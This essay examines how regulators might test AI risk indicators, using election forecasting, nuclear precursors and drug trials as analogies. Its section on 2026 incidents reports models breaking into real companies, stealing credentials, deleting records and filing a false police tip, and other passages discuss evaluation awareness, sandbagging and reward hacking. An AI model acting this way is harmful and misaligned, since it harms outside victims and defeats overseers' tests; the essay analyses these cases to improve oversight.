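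Kaplan also objects that developers could change the loss without changing the model's abilities much, for example by altering the training data or the format of the test. His remaining objection is that if companies had to stop lowering loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. A model that learns from rewards can learn to earn them in ways its developer didn't intend.

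Anthropic would instead track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures relate more directly to Kaplan's main worry, AI improving itself without human oversight. They are also harder to measure than loss, which is why Anthropic had to rely heavily on a staff survey to judge Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and to keep helping outside evaluators who audit developers.

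### Can companies compare their losses?

Models from different companies can have different losses per token on the same text even if they predict it equally well, because the companies split text into tokens differently. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Smaller tokens are easier to predict on average, so Anthropic's loss per token comes out lower.

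Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. One divides the passage into 130 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.92. The other divides it into 180, so its loss per token is 0.67, which is below the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities. A common limit on loss per token would stop the second model's developer long before the first's.

A simple fix for this problem is to divide the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens. OpenAI staff told Manheim that the adjustment would be easy and that they weren't making a specific proposal. He complained that a rival shouldn't have to argue for a fair version of the rule.

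Changing the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, can also distort one company's own trend. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokeniser produced fewer tokens, some of GPT-4o's improvement would not show up, and the trend before 2026 would look flatter than it was.

### Gaming and overhang

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) studied a simple version of the idea for the AI Futures Project in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Under this version, developers would train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. The paper gives an extreme example of how a company could cheat, by training a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still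 be extremely capable. This trick would be obvious, but a company might find a subtler one.

Auditors could look for tricks by reading the training code and data, and by training the model a little more to bring out hidden abilities. But Larsen and colleagues warn that honest changes can be hard to distinguish from gaming. For instance, a company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which might worsen its loss on the next token. Manheim still thinks that loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives as long as nobody deliberately sabotages it, but a legally binding limit would give companies a reason to do so.

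The limit could also build up what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Researchers would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in place, even if their companies couldn't use them to lower loss further. If the limit ended, or another country or company stole the discoveries, progress could jump most of the way back to its original path. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms too.

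Despite these problems, Larsen and colleagues think the limit would do more good than harm. It would gain time, and an overhang would make things worse only if faster progress later did more harm than the delay did good. Developers could fix loopholes as they found them, as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance. Larsen and colleagues also accept that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. They see that as a reason to add more limits, and don't think it makes this one useless.

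### How much would a limit slow progress?

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov estimated how fast models have improved at the same loss. He measured the losses of 19 downloadable reasoning models, released from January 2025 to July 2026, on fresh text and code, and corrected for differences in how the models split text into tokens. He then fitted a formula that predicted their scores on Epoch's index from loss and release date.

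At a fixed pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That was about 52 per cent (95 per cent interval 35 to 75) of the 13.3 points a year that the best downloadable models gained over the same period. If the pattern carried over to the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov's R-squared of 0.90 needs the same caution as an election forecaster's, because he calculated it on the same models he used to fit the formula. His estimate barely changed with the kind of text, but it changed more with narrower samples, such as models from only one company. It is harder to know whether the estimate would hold if pretraining were actually limited, because his models come from a period when developers could improve it freely. Under a limit, developers would have more staff and computing power for reinforcement learning, so half the pace could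 be too low an estimate of the progress that remained.

### The four weaknesses

Hidden search is a smaller problem for loss than for election formulas. Developers already minimise loss in pretraining, so Pachocki didn't need to try dozens of indicators to find it. But OpenAI matched abilities to losses after it knew what each model could do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. For example, the chart labels a loss of 0.871 "useful programmer" but has no such label for GPT-4.5, whose loss was almost as low a year earlier. A company that used these labels to set a limit would be relying on a fit to past cases.

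The margin of error is also unclear. OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of its curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. The sample is also all code, on which recent models have trained more heavily. Smith, Richardson, Dodge and others (2023) built a test covering 546 kinds of text and code so that researchers wouldn't have to assume that loss on one kind carries over to the rest. Ivanov found that losses on web text, code and a mixed collection rose and fell together, which is reassuring. But some individual datasets agreed less well, and OpenAI's measurements come from only one source.

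The most serious weakness is that the relation between loss and capability can change. At Ivanov's rate of 6.9 points a year, models at the same loss would gain nearly 14 points in two years, slightly more than the best downloadable models gained in one year. A limit that was cautious when developers agreed on it would soon allow much more capable models. Regulators could tighten the limit, but a company can't easily undo finished pretraining. And the index measures capability, so none of this evidence shows how loss is related to harm.

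New cases arrive much faster than in elections. In 2026 OpenAI released models with five successively lower losses in nine months, so Pachocki's forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 could face its first test in 2027. But he hasn't said which capabilities would count as transformative, so almost any impressive result would seem to confirm the forecast. To make it properly testable, he would have to name, before OpenAI trains such a model, the tasks he expects it to complete and some he expects it to fail.

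## How can an indicator be tested when the event it warns of has hardly ever happened?

The usual way to test an indicator is to count the events it missed and its false alarms on new cases. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophes, because none have happened. A regulator can only test the indicator on something else, such as near misses, intermediate outcomes or disasters in other fields. Even when the event happens regularly, as elections do, a direct test can take too long to be practical.

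### How long a direct test takes

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, studied how long it would take to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. They imagined a forecaster with a fixed probability of picking the winner and a pundit who tosses a coin, then calculated how many elections it would take for the forecaster to have a 95 per cent chance of having called more of them correctly than the pundit.

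Suppose the forecaster is right 75 per cent of the time, as the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight was over four elections, and the pundit is right half the time. The forecaster is ahead after one election only if the forecaster is right and the pundit is wrong, which has a 37.5 per cent chance (0.75 × 0.5). The pundit has a 12.5 per cent chance of being ahead, and otherwise they are level. The forecaster's chance of being ahead passes 95 per cent only after 24 elections.

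| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

These figures are optimistic, because they assume that the forecaster's skill never changes and that each election is independent of the last. Telling two good forecasters apart takes far longer. In another calculation, one candidate had a true 89 per cent chance of winning every election. A forecaster who always said 89 per cent needed 2,588 years to be reliably ahead of one who always said 85 per cent.

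Grimmer and colleagues also show how little evidence forecasts of individual states add. If the errors in any two of N states have a correlation of ρ, and each has a variance of σ², the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy after T elections is:

σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ (N × T) + σ²ρ ÷ T

Adding states reduces the first term but not the second. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, 50 states contain about as much information as three independent ones, and even an unlimited number of counties would contain only as much as 3.3 independent ones. The same arithmetic applies to AI incidents that share a cause.

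The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with much of this, but *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (Gelman, 2024) objects that counting only wins and losses ignores the margin of victory. Nobody would have thought the 1984 election was a toss-up, and predicting a landslide to within a few points is evidence of some skill. Grimmer and his colleagues replied that forecasters who are right 85 per cent of the time would still need 48 years to show that they do better than a coin toss. This doesn't answer Gelman's objection, because it still counts only wins and losses.

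They do agree that a few elections can expose a terrible forecast, such as the 99 per cent chance of winning that some models gave Hillary Clinton in 2016, but can't show which of several reasonable forecasts is best.

Gelman's objection suggests that anyone testing an AI indicator should record how much damage each incident did, as well as whether one happened. In the same exchange, G. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight suggested that forecasters should have to beat a sensible simple rule, such as predicting that each state will vote as it did last time, because beating a coin flip is too easy. For AI, a comparable rule might be to flag each leading company's newest large model.

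### No disasters, or three

Surgeons face a similar problem when they report a series of operations in which nobody died. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a formula known as the rule of three. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

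p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is more than 30

A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk of death per operation is below 1 per cent.

Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 165 AI models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. If none of them caused a catastrophe, the upper limit on the risk would be 3/165, or 1.8 per cent per model. At that rate, the next 165 models would cause three catastrophes on average. The calculation also assumes that the next models will be like the previous ones, but they will probably be more capable.

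*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) cautions that using the upper limit as the risk estimate, to be safe, can lead to poor decisions later. Suppose one model has passed 10 safety tests without a failure and another has passed 1,000. Their upper limits are 26 per cent and 0.3 per cent, so a regulator who ranked models by upper limit would treat the first as nearly 90 times as dangerous, when the only known difference is how much testing each has had. The paper recommends combining the clean record with other information about the risk. With AI, most of that information is expert opinion, so the test would depend partly on the judgment that the indicator was supposed to improve on.

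Suppose that three disasters have happened and an indicator flagged all of them. If the indicator catches a share r of disasters in the long run, its chance of catching all three is r³, which is 5 per cent when r is about 0.37. An indicator with a perfect record so far could therefore be missing nearly two-thirds of disasters in the long run. It would have to catch 59 in a row before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 95 per cent of them.

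A perfect record of catching disasters also leaves out false alarms, since an indicator that flags every model will catch every disaster. The record is even weaker evidence if someone tried many indicators and reported only the one that worked. If they tried 20 useless indicators, each of which flags half of all models at random, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one flagged all three disasters.

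### Near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide more data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied them since 1979, when it set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A precursor is an event that could have damaged a reactor's core if other things had also gone wrong.

The law requires nuclear plants to report equipment failures and other unusual events. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an initial screening removes about 85 per cent of the reports. Analysts assess the remaining reports with a computer model of the plant that contains the sequences of failures that could lead to core damage. They enter the equipment that failed and calculate the probability that the rest of the sequence would have followed.

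In an invented example, a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. If the other fails 1 time in 50, and the crew then fails to restore power soon enough 1 time in 20, the probability of core damage was 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page sets the minimum probability for most precursors at 1 in a million and calls an event "significant" at 1 in 1,000 or higher. The table shows some significant precursors.

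| Date | Plant | What happened | Probability of core damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1975 | Browns Ferry 1 | An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled the emergency cooling | 0.4 |
| September 1977 | Davis-Besse | A relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open | 0.001 |
| March 1978 | Rancho Seco | Instruments failed and a steam generator boiled dry | 0.3 |
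| April 1978 | Three Mile Island 2 | Steam relief valves took about four minutes to close properly | 0.006 |
| February 2002 | Davis-Besse | Inspectors found leaks and damage in the reactor's lid, along with other faults | 0.006 |

In the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, a relief valve stuck open, as one had at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier. A list of precursors could therefore have helped engineers find a dangerous fault before it caused an accident. It would have been much less useful for predicting which plant would have the accident. The NRC lists 36 significant precursors before the accident, only one of them at Three Mile Island 2. Davis-Besse, Browns Ferry 1 and Point Beach 1 had three each, and none of them has ever had a core-damage accident. Even this comparison overstates how well the method would have worked, because the NRC analysed the earlier events after the accident,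 when it already knew what kind of failure to look for.

Analysts can also use precursors to estimate how often accidents should happen. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that the 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 implied 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). The 58 precursors from 1980 and 1981 implied only 0.16. Since then, about 100 US reactors have run for some 40 years, or 4,000 reactor-years, without core damage. The 1970s rate implies about nine accidents over that period. By the rule of three, the true rate was probably below 0.75 per 1,000 reactor-years, which is consistent with the later estimate.

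Bringing that limit down to 0.16 would take about another 150 years of accident-free operation. Near misses gave the NRC an estimate in two years that would take nearly two centuries to establish by waiting for accidents. That long wait also makes the estimate almost impossible to check. The real rate could be four times higher and the clean record would still be unsurprising.

A simple count of near misses can also mislead, because a few of them may account for most of the danger. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and just two made up about 65 per cent of the total risk. Preventing half of the other 72 would have cut the count almost in half but reduced the total risk by less than a fifth.

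Another difficulty is that analysts change how they count. Sattison explains that the NRC revised its screening rules and plant models so often that it would be wrong to read an overall trend in risk from its reports. The NRC now reports a statistically significant fall in precursors since 1969, but acknowledges that it probably undercounted them in the 1970s and 1980s and may have overestimated the danger of some early ones. The number of precursors has probably fallen a lot, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

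Sattison lists what an industry needs for a programme like this, and the AI industry has little of it. Nuclear plants must report incidents by law, and the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant who would notice an unreported incident. AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to look for and disclose, and New York's reporting law will cover only the largest models.

The lack of a good risk model is even harder to fix. Engineers know most of the ways a reactor core can overheat, so they can estimate how close an event came to causing that. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AI model breaking into a company's database could lead to a catastrophe. A regulator can collect AI near misses and learn which faults recur, but it could only guess the probability that a given near miss would have become a catastrophe.

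### Surrogate outcomes

Doctors often judge a treatment by a surrogate outcome, which changes sooner than the outcome they care about. In the 1980s they knew that people who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so many doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this hope. Its researchers first gave patients the drugs and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue with a drug or take a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5 per cent).

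Extra heartbeats were still a good indicator of which patients were in danger. But suppressing them did not remove the danger, and the drugs caused separate harm that a count of extra beats couldn't show. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. The drugs would have looked like a success if the researchers had not also counted deaths.

AI developers use artificial scenarios as surrogates for real situations to test whether a model will misbehave. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 got a perfect score on one such set of scenarios after Anthropic had improved its training. Yet when Anthropic released the model, it chose not to publish full results from an expanded version of these tests. Anthropic explained in the release documents, quoted by Willison (2025), that Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was being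 tested, so the company did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real situation of that kind.

Training could improve the score by making the model behave better or by making it better at recognising the test. A developer can't tell which from the score alone, just as doctors couldn't tell a helpful drug from a deadly one by counting extra heartbeats. To find out, the developer has to compare test scores with how models behave in real use. The laboratory trial of novices using AI made this kind of comparison for biology, and the benefit of using AI was much less clear than the test scores had suggested.

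It is safer to use a surrogate to decide what to investigate than to show that a fix has worked. A bad score on a misbehaviour test, for example, is a good reason to investigate a model. But if the developer then retrains the model and the score improves, the regulator needs separate evidence that the model's behaviour has improved.

### Borrowed cases

Another option is to develop an indicator using similar disasters and hope that it also works for the event in question. Economists did this when they used the financial crises of earlier decades to build early-warning systems. They could then test the warning signs on the 2008 crisis.

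In one of the best-known tests, carried out in 2009, Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel measured how badly the 2008 financial crisis had hit 107 countries. They combined the changes in each country's output, stock market, credit rating and exchange rate during 2008, then compared the results with more than 60 possible causes, including house prices, trade imbalances and bank regulation, all measured in 2006 or earlier. Most of the commonly cited causes had no reliable connection with how badly a country was hit. Rose and Spiegel also pointed out that their test was easier than a real forecast, because they knew a crisis had happened and only had to explain where it was worst, while an early-warning system must also predict when one will happen.

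Jeffrey Frankel and George Saravelos got a more encouraging result by first reviewing more than 80 earlier papers to find the indicators with the best record in past crises. The top two were a central bank's currency reserves and movements in the exchange rate. Countries with larger reserves in 2007 tended to suffer less in 2008 and 2009. Borrowed cases can therefore be useful, especially when earlier research narrows the list of indicators before they are tested on a new case. But 107 countries in a single global crisis provide far fewer than 107 independent tests, so neither study establishes how well the indicators would predict the next crisis.

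Borrowing cases from another kind of event works best when the new harm happens in much the same way as the old one. Criminals who use AI to break into computers have similar aims and targets to those who don't, so past cyberattacks are relevant to that risk. There is no obvious source of similar cases for the risk of a highly capable model acting against its developer's wishes. Grimmer and colleagues similarly doubt that a forecaster's record in sports or congressional races is much evidence of how well they can forecast presidential elections, even though all three involve predicting the result of a contest.

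### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI developers began to disclose incidents in which their own models had caused real but limited harm. Anthropic described three on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had told its models to break into fictional targets and find a hidden piece of information, and had told them they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access, and they attacked real organisations. Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September and added a fourth incident.

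Fortune reported in October 2026 that, in a separate case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes Haiku 4.5 as part of its "small, fast model class".

| Model | What it did | Near the top of capability rankings? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Yes |
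| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Yes |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real | Yes, but unreleased |
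| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sent a false tip to the police | No |

A rule that flagged models near the top of the benchmark rankings would have caught four of the five. A compute threshold would probably have done about as well, although Anthropic has not published the training compute of these models. The Opus and Mythos models are large and almost certainly exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Haiku 4.5 might exceed it too, despite being small. A threshold that rose with the compute of the largest training runs would be much more likely to miss Haiku 4.5.

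A result of four out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 34 per cent, by the same calculation as for the three disasters. That limit should be even lower, because the incidents are not independent. All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside company, and the same kind of configuration error made them possible, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

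The four incidents also come from a biased sample. Developers test hacking ability most intensively on their strongest models, so those models had the most opportunities to attack a real system by mistake. If 90 per cent of the runs with accidental internet access used leading models, and every run was equally likely to go wrong regardless of the model's capability, there would still be a 66 per cent chance that all four incidents involved leading models. To find out whether capability mattered, a regulator would need to know how many such runs each model had.

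The better evidence comes from later experiments in which Anthropic put several models through a simulation of a situation like the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All three are leading models, so neither a compute threshold nor a benchmark ranking would have singled out the one that behaved worst. A weakness of the simulation is that the models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings weren't real.

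Little of the damage required exceptional skill. Anthropic found that the models in the three incidents it disclosed in July had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, rather than complex software flaws. Filling in a form on a police website takes even less skill. Whether a model had live internet access and whether anyone was watching probably mattered more than its exact score on a hacking test. A regulator trying to predict such incidents might do better to ask about those conditions than to adjust a compute threshold.

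Anthropic never planned to release the research model, and the January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6. A rule that applies only when a company puts a model on the market would have missed both, whatever indicator it used.

These incidents can reasonably represent other cases in which a model with powerful tools pursues its task recklessly. They are much weaker evidence of how often that happens in ordinary use, because the models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic found that one of these safeguards would have blocked the three break-ins it studied in depth. The incidents also can't test an indicator of deliberate misuse, since no human attacker was involved. They can't test an indicator of a model hiding its intentions from its developer either, since Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task.

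So few cases are also easy to overinterpret. In July, Anthropic noted that only the most recent of the three models had stopped after identifying its target as real, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might be behaving more appropriately. When Anthropic later reran that model, a research model, from points in the same incident, it usually carried on attacking, so it may have stopped by chance the first time.

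### A procedure for testing an indicator

Because catastrophes are too rare to test an indicator on, a regulator can instead test whether it predicts smaller harms that do happen. For example, it could test whether the models that score above 50 per cent on a hacking benchmark are the most likely to break into systems without permission.

The regulator should fix the indicator and the outcome in writing before collecting any results. This means specifying the version of the benchmark, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts for the indicator, and defining an incident and a scale for its severity for the outcome. The definition of an incident can change how many cases are counted. In July Anthropic considered the break-ins closer to operational failures than to misalignment, but about six weeks later it concluded that the models' behaviour had been misaligned. A test of an indicator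 of misalignment would therefore have counted no cases in August and several in September. The three incidents from July would have counted from the start under a definition based on what happened to the victims, such as "the model entered a system without its owner's permission".

The regulator should then publish every version of the indicator it tried, including those it rejected. If it compared five benchmarks with four possible cut-offs each, readers need to know that the chosen version was the best of 20. It should also publish the cases it used to choose that version, because they can no longer be used to test it.

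The real test has to use models released after that date. The regulator needs results for models below the cut-off as well as above it, or it won't find the dangerous models that the indicator missed. It also needs to know how many hours or runs each model had in which an incident could have occurred. A model with one incident in 1,000 runs is more worrying than one with two incidents in a million.

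Someone also has to look for the incidents. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and missed the fourth incident because it overlooked some relevant records. The company later searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Applying the rule of three to that result would give an extremely low upper limit on the risk, but the limit is valid only if the search would have found any incident in the records. A regulator can check this by planting known incidents in the records and counting how many the search finds.

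The regulator should also report the results under other reasonable choices, such as a different way of counting break-ins. Opus 4.7 accounts for one of Anthropic's four break-ins, or 25 per cent. But it attacked the same company in four separate runs, and the other three models had one run each, so counting by run, it accounts for four out of seven, or 57 per cent. An indicator that singled out Opus 4.7 would look poor if break-ins were counted and decent if runs were. If a small change like this reverses the conclusion, there isn't yet enough evidence to draw one. The benchmark is also worth running only if it does better than a simple rule, such as flagging each leading company's newest large model, so the regulator should compare the two.

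Finally, the regulator should say in advance what result would make it drop the indicator. Suppose it expects the benchmark to flag at least 80 per cent of the models that cause incidents. It could promise to withdraw the benchmark if it misses five or more of the first ten such models. If the regulator is right and the incidents are independent, the chance of withdrawing a good indicator by mistake is only about 3 per cent. If the benchmark catches only 40 per cent, the chance of withdrawing it is 83 per cent. The regulator should set a similar limit on false alarms, so that it would also drop an indicator that flags everything.

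Ten independent incidents may take years to collect, and the benchmark could saturate in the meantime. So the promise should also include an expiry date, after which the regulator has to justify the indicator again using the latest models.

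## How should indicators and judgment be combined?

Election forecasters can average polls, expert forecasts and fundamentals models. Graefe tried this on the four presidential elections from 2004 to 2016. An expert's forecast averaged with that day's polls missed by 1.4 points, 5 per cent less than the polls alone. Adding a fundamentals forecast, with equal weight on all three, lowered the error to 1.2 points, which was 19 per cent below the polls' error and 24 per cent below the typical expert's.

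Adding the fundamentals forecast helped even though it was by far the least accurate of the three, with an average error of 3.2 points. Experts and polls had erred in the same direction in every election, probably because the experts relied heavily on polls. The fundamentals forecast was always too favourable to the Republicans, so averaging cancelled part of the error in 2004 and 2016, when experts and polls were too favourable to the Democrats.

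Averaging helps most when the true result lies between the forecasts. If one forecast is 2 points too high and another is 4 points too low, their average is 1 point too low, which is closer than either forecast. If they are 2 and 4 points too high, the average is 3 points too high, which is worse than the better forecast. Graefe's results fit this pattern. The three-way average beat both the polls and the typical expert only in 2004 and 2016. In the other two elections, all three sources erred in the same direction. Four elections are too few to trust the exact percentages.

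More evidence supports combining formulas with one another. In *Accuracy gains from conservative forecasting*, Graefe, Green and Armstrong (2019) took 19 published formulas covering 154 elections in ten countries and predicted each election from the others. Averaging the forecasts of the eight US formulas cut their error by 36 per cent. Moving each formula's fitted weights towards equality cut the error by 2 to 8 per cent, depending on the size of the adjustment. Shrinking all the weights towards zero by a tenth cut it by 2 per cent, and further shrinking generally made the forecasts worse.

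These figures are somewhat sensitive to the details. *Do econometric models provide more accurate forecasts when they are more conservative?* (Graefe, Green and Armstrong, 2015), an earlier draft with 18 formulas, found a 10 per cent gain from equal weights and none from shrinking. Both versions used leave-one-out tests, which can't detect a hidden search for variables. But in both, combining different formulas cut the error more than adjusting the weights within one. For US elections, putting all 24 variables from the eight formulas into a single formula with equal weights gave a still larger cut of 43 per cent in the 2019 version.

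### Three indicators

Suppose a regulator has three indicators, each of which flags 70 per cent of dangerous AI models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, all three miss 2.7 per cent of dangerous models (0.3³), so a regulator who acts when any one of them flags a model catches 97 per cent. All three correctly pass 73 per cent of harmless models (0.9³), so the same rule raises false alarms on 27 per cent of harmless models.

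The regulator could instead require two flags. That catches 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or 78 per cent, of dangerous models, with false alarms on 3 per cent of safe ones. Requiring two flags improves both rates compared with a single indicator, which moving that indicator's threshold can't do. For 200 models, 10 of them dangerous, one indicator would catch 7 and raise 19 false alarms. Requiring two flags would catch about 8 and raise about 5.

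The gain shrinks quickly if the indicators fail together. The middle column of the table shows the case where they all give the same answer half the time and are independent otherwise.

| Rule | Independent | Same answer half the time | Always the same answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one flags | 97% caught, 27% false alarms | 84% caught, 19% false alarms | 70% caught, 10% false alarms |
| At least two flag | 78% caught, 3% false alarms | 74% caught, 6% false alarms | 70% caught, 10% false alarms |

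AI indicators probably fail together. A model that deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test could appear safe on hacking, biology and autonomy tests at once. If a fifth of dangerous models could do this, no number of such tests would catch more than 80 per cent of them. A count of training compute is cruder than any of these tests, but a model can't lower it by pretending to be weak. It may therefore add more to two good tests than a third good test would, much as the fundamentals forecast helped polls and experts. Kaplan's proposed measures, which include a model's ability to evade monitoring, are also more varied than three benchmarks of the same kind.

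### Broken legs

Averaging suits forecasts better than decisions about a particular model, where somebody usually has to accept or overrule the indicator. Paul Meehl described the best case for overruling in his 1954 book. A formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would overrule the formula, even though it has no variable for broken legs and nobody has collected data on how they affect trips to the cinema.

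The broken leg justifies an override because it is a definite fact, the formula doesn't include it, and its effect is almost certain. Most reasons for an override are weaker, and people tend to see such exceptions more often than they occur. Suppose a formula that gives yes-or-no answers is right in 80 per cent of ordinary cases and always wrong in broken-leg cases. A reviewer reverses 20 of its answers, but only 5 of those are real broken-leg cases. The reviewer is right in those 5 and in the 3 of the other 15 where the formula happened to be wrong. That makes 8 right answers, whereas the formula alone would have given 12.

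In practice, overrides have a mixed record. In 2009 Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues published a study of more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies whose staff could adjust a computer's figures. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Large adjustments helped most, perhaps because staff made them when they knew something specific, while small ones often did harm. Upward adjustments were less reliable than downward ones, which suggests that staff were too optimistic. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found a worse result in 2018 at 15 firms that used a test to screen job applicants. The more often managers went against the test's recommendations, the sooner their hires tended to leave.

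The experts in Graefe's study were in effect overriding the polls, and averaging an expert's forecast with the polls halves the expert's adjustment. Full adjustments made forecasts 7 per cent less accurate than the polls, while half adjustments made them 5 per cent more accurate, because the experts had useful information but gave it too much weight.

A rule for overriding an AI indicator should require a specific fact that the indicator leaves out and that somebody else can check. Leaked test answers would qualify, since an evaluator can write new questions and see whether the score falls, but a general impression among a developer's staff that the model isn't dangerous would not. The person who decides should not stand to gain from the release and should put the reason in writing beforehand. An override should expire when the model gets new tools or further training. Someone should also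 keep a public count of how the overridden cases turned out, to show whether the overrides were right more often than the indicator.

Experts should need stronger evidence to clear a model that an indicator flagged than to examine one it missed. Examining a model takes some time and money, so a plausible worry should be enough. Clearing a flagged model could let a catastrophe happen, so it needs nearly conclusive evidence that the indicator is wrong in that case.

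### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic had to combine a number with judgment in 2026, when it considered whether AI was dramatically speeding up its own research. The company worries that such a speed-up would make every other AI risk develop faster. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic treats the threshold for such a speed-up as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, with two years of past progress happening in one.

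Applying the factor of 2 takes a lot of judgment, even though the number looks precise. Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without much help from AI. It must also find it plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, explains much of the doubling, and think further acceleration is likely if the trend continues.

The result also depends on what Anthropic measures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that staff informally estimated that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. Neither figure means that AI is improving 8 or 12 times as fast.

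Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR but was giving a personal view, explains how a large gain in labour could produce a much smaller gain in progress. Capabilities depend on both computing power and algorithms, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments that use computing power. If the two matter equally, doubling the pace of improvement takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that labour must now be about ten times as productive to double overall progress. A company that used staff productivity as its indicator would therefore see it double long before progress did.

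Anthropic's evidence got harder to interpret during the year. In its February report, the company relied on a staff survey, which METR (2026) considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog review of that month's report, points out that the company's best task-based tests had saturated by then. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

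METR read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Describing 1.97 as less than 2 is accurate, but the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

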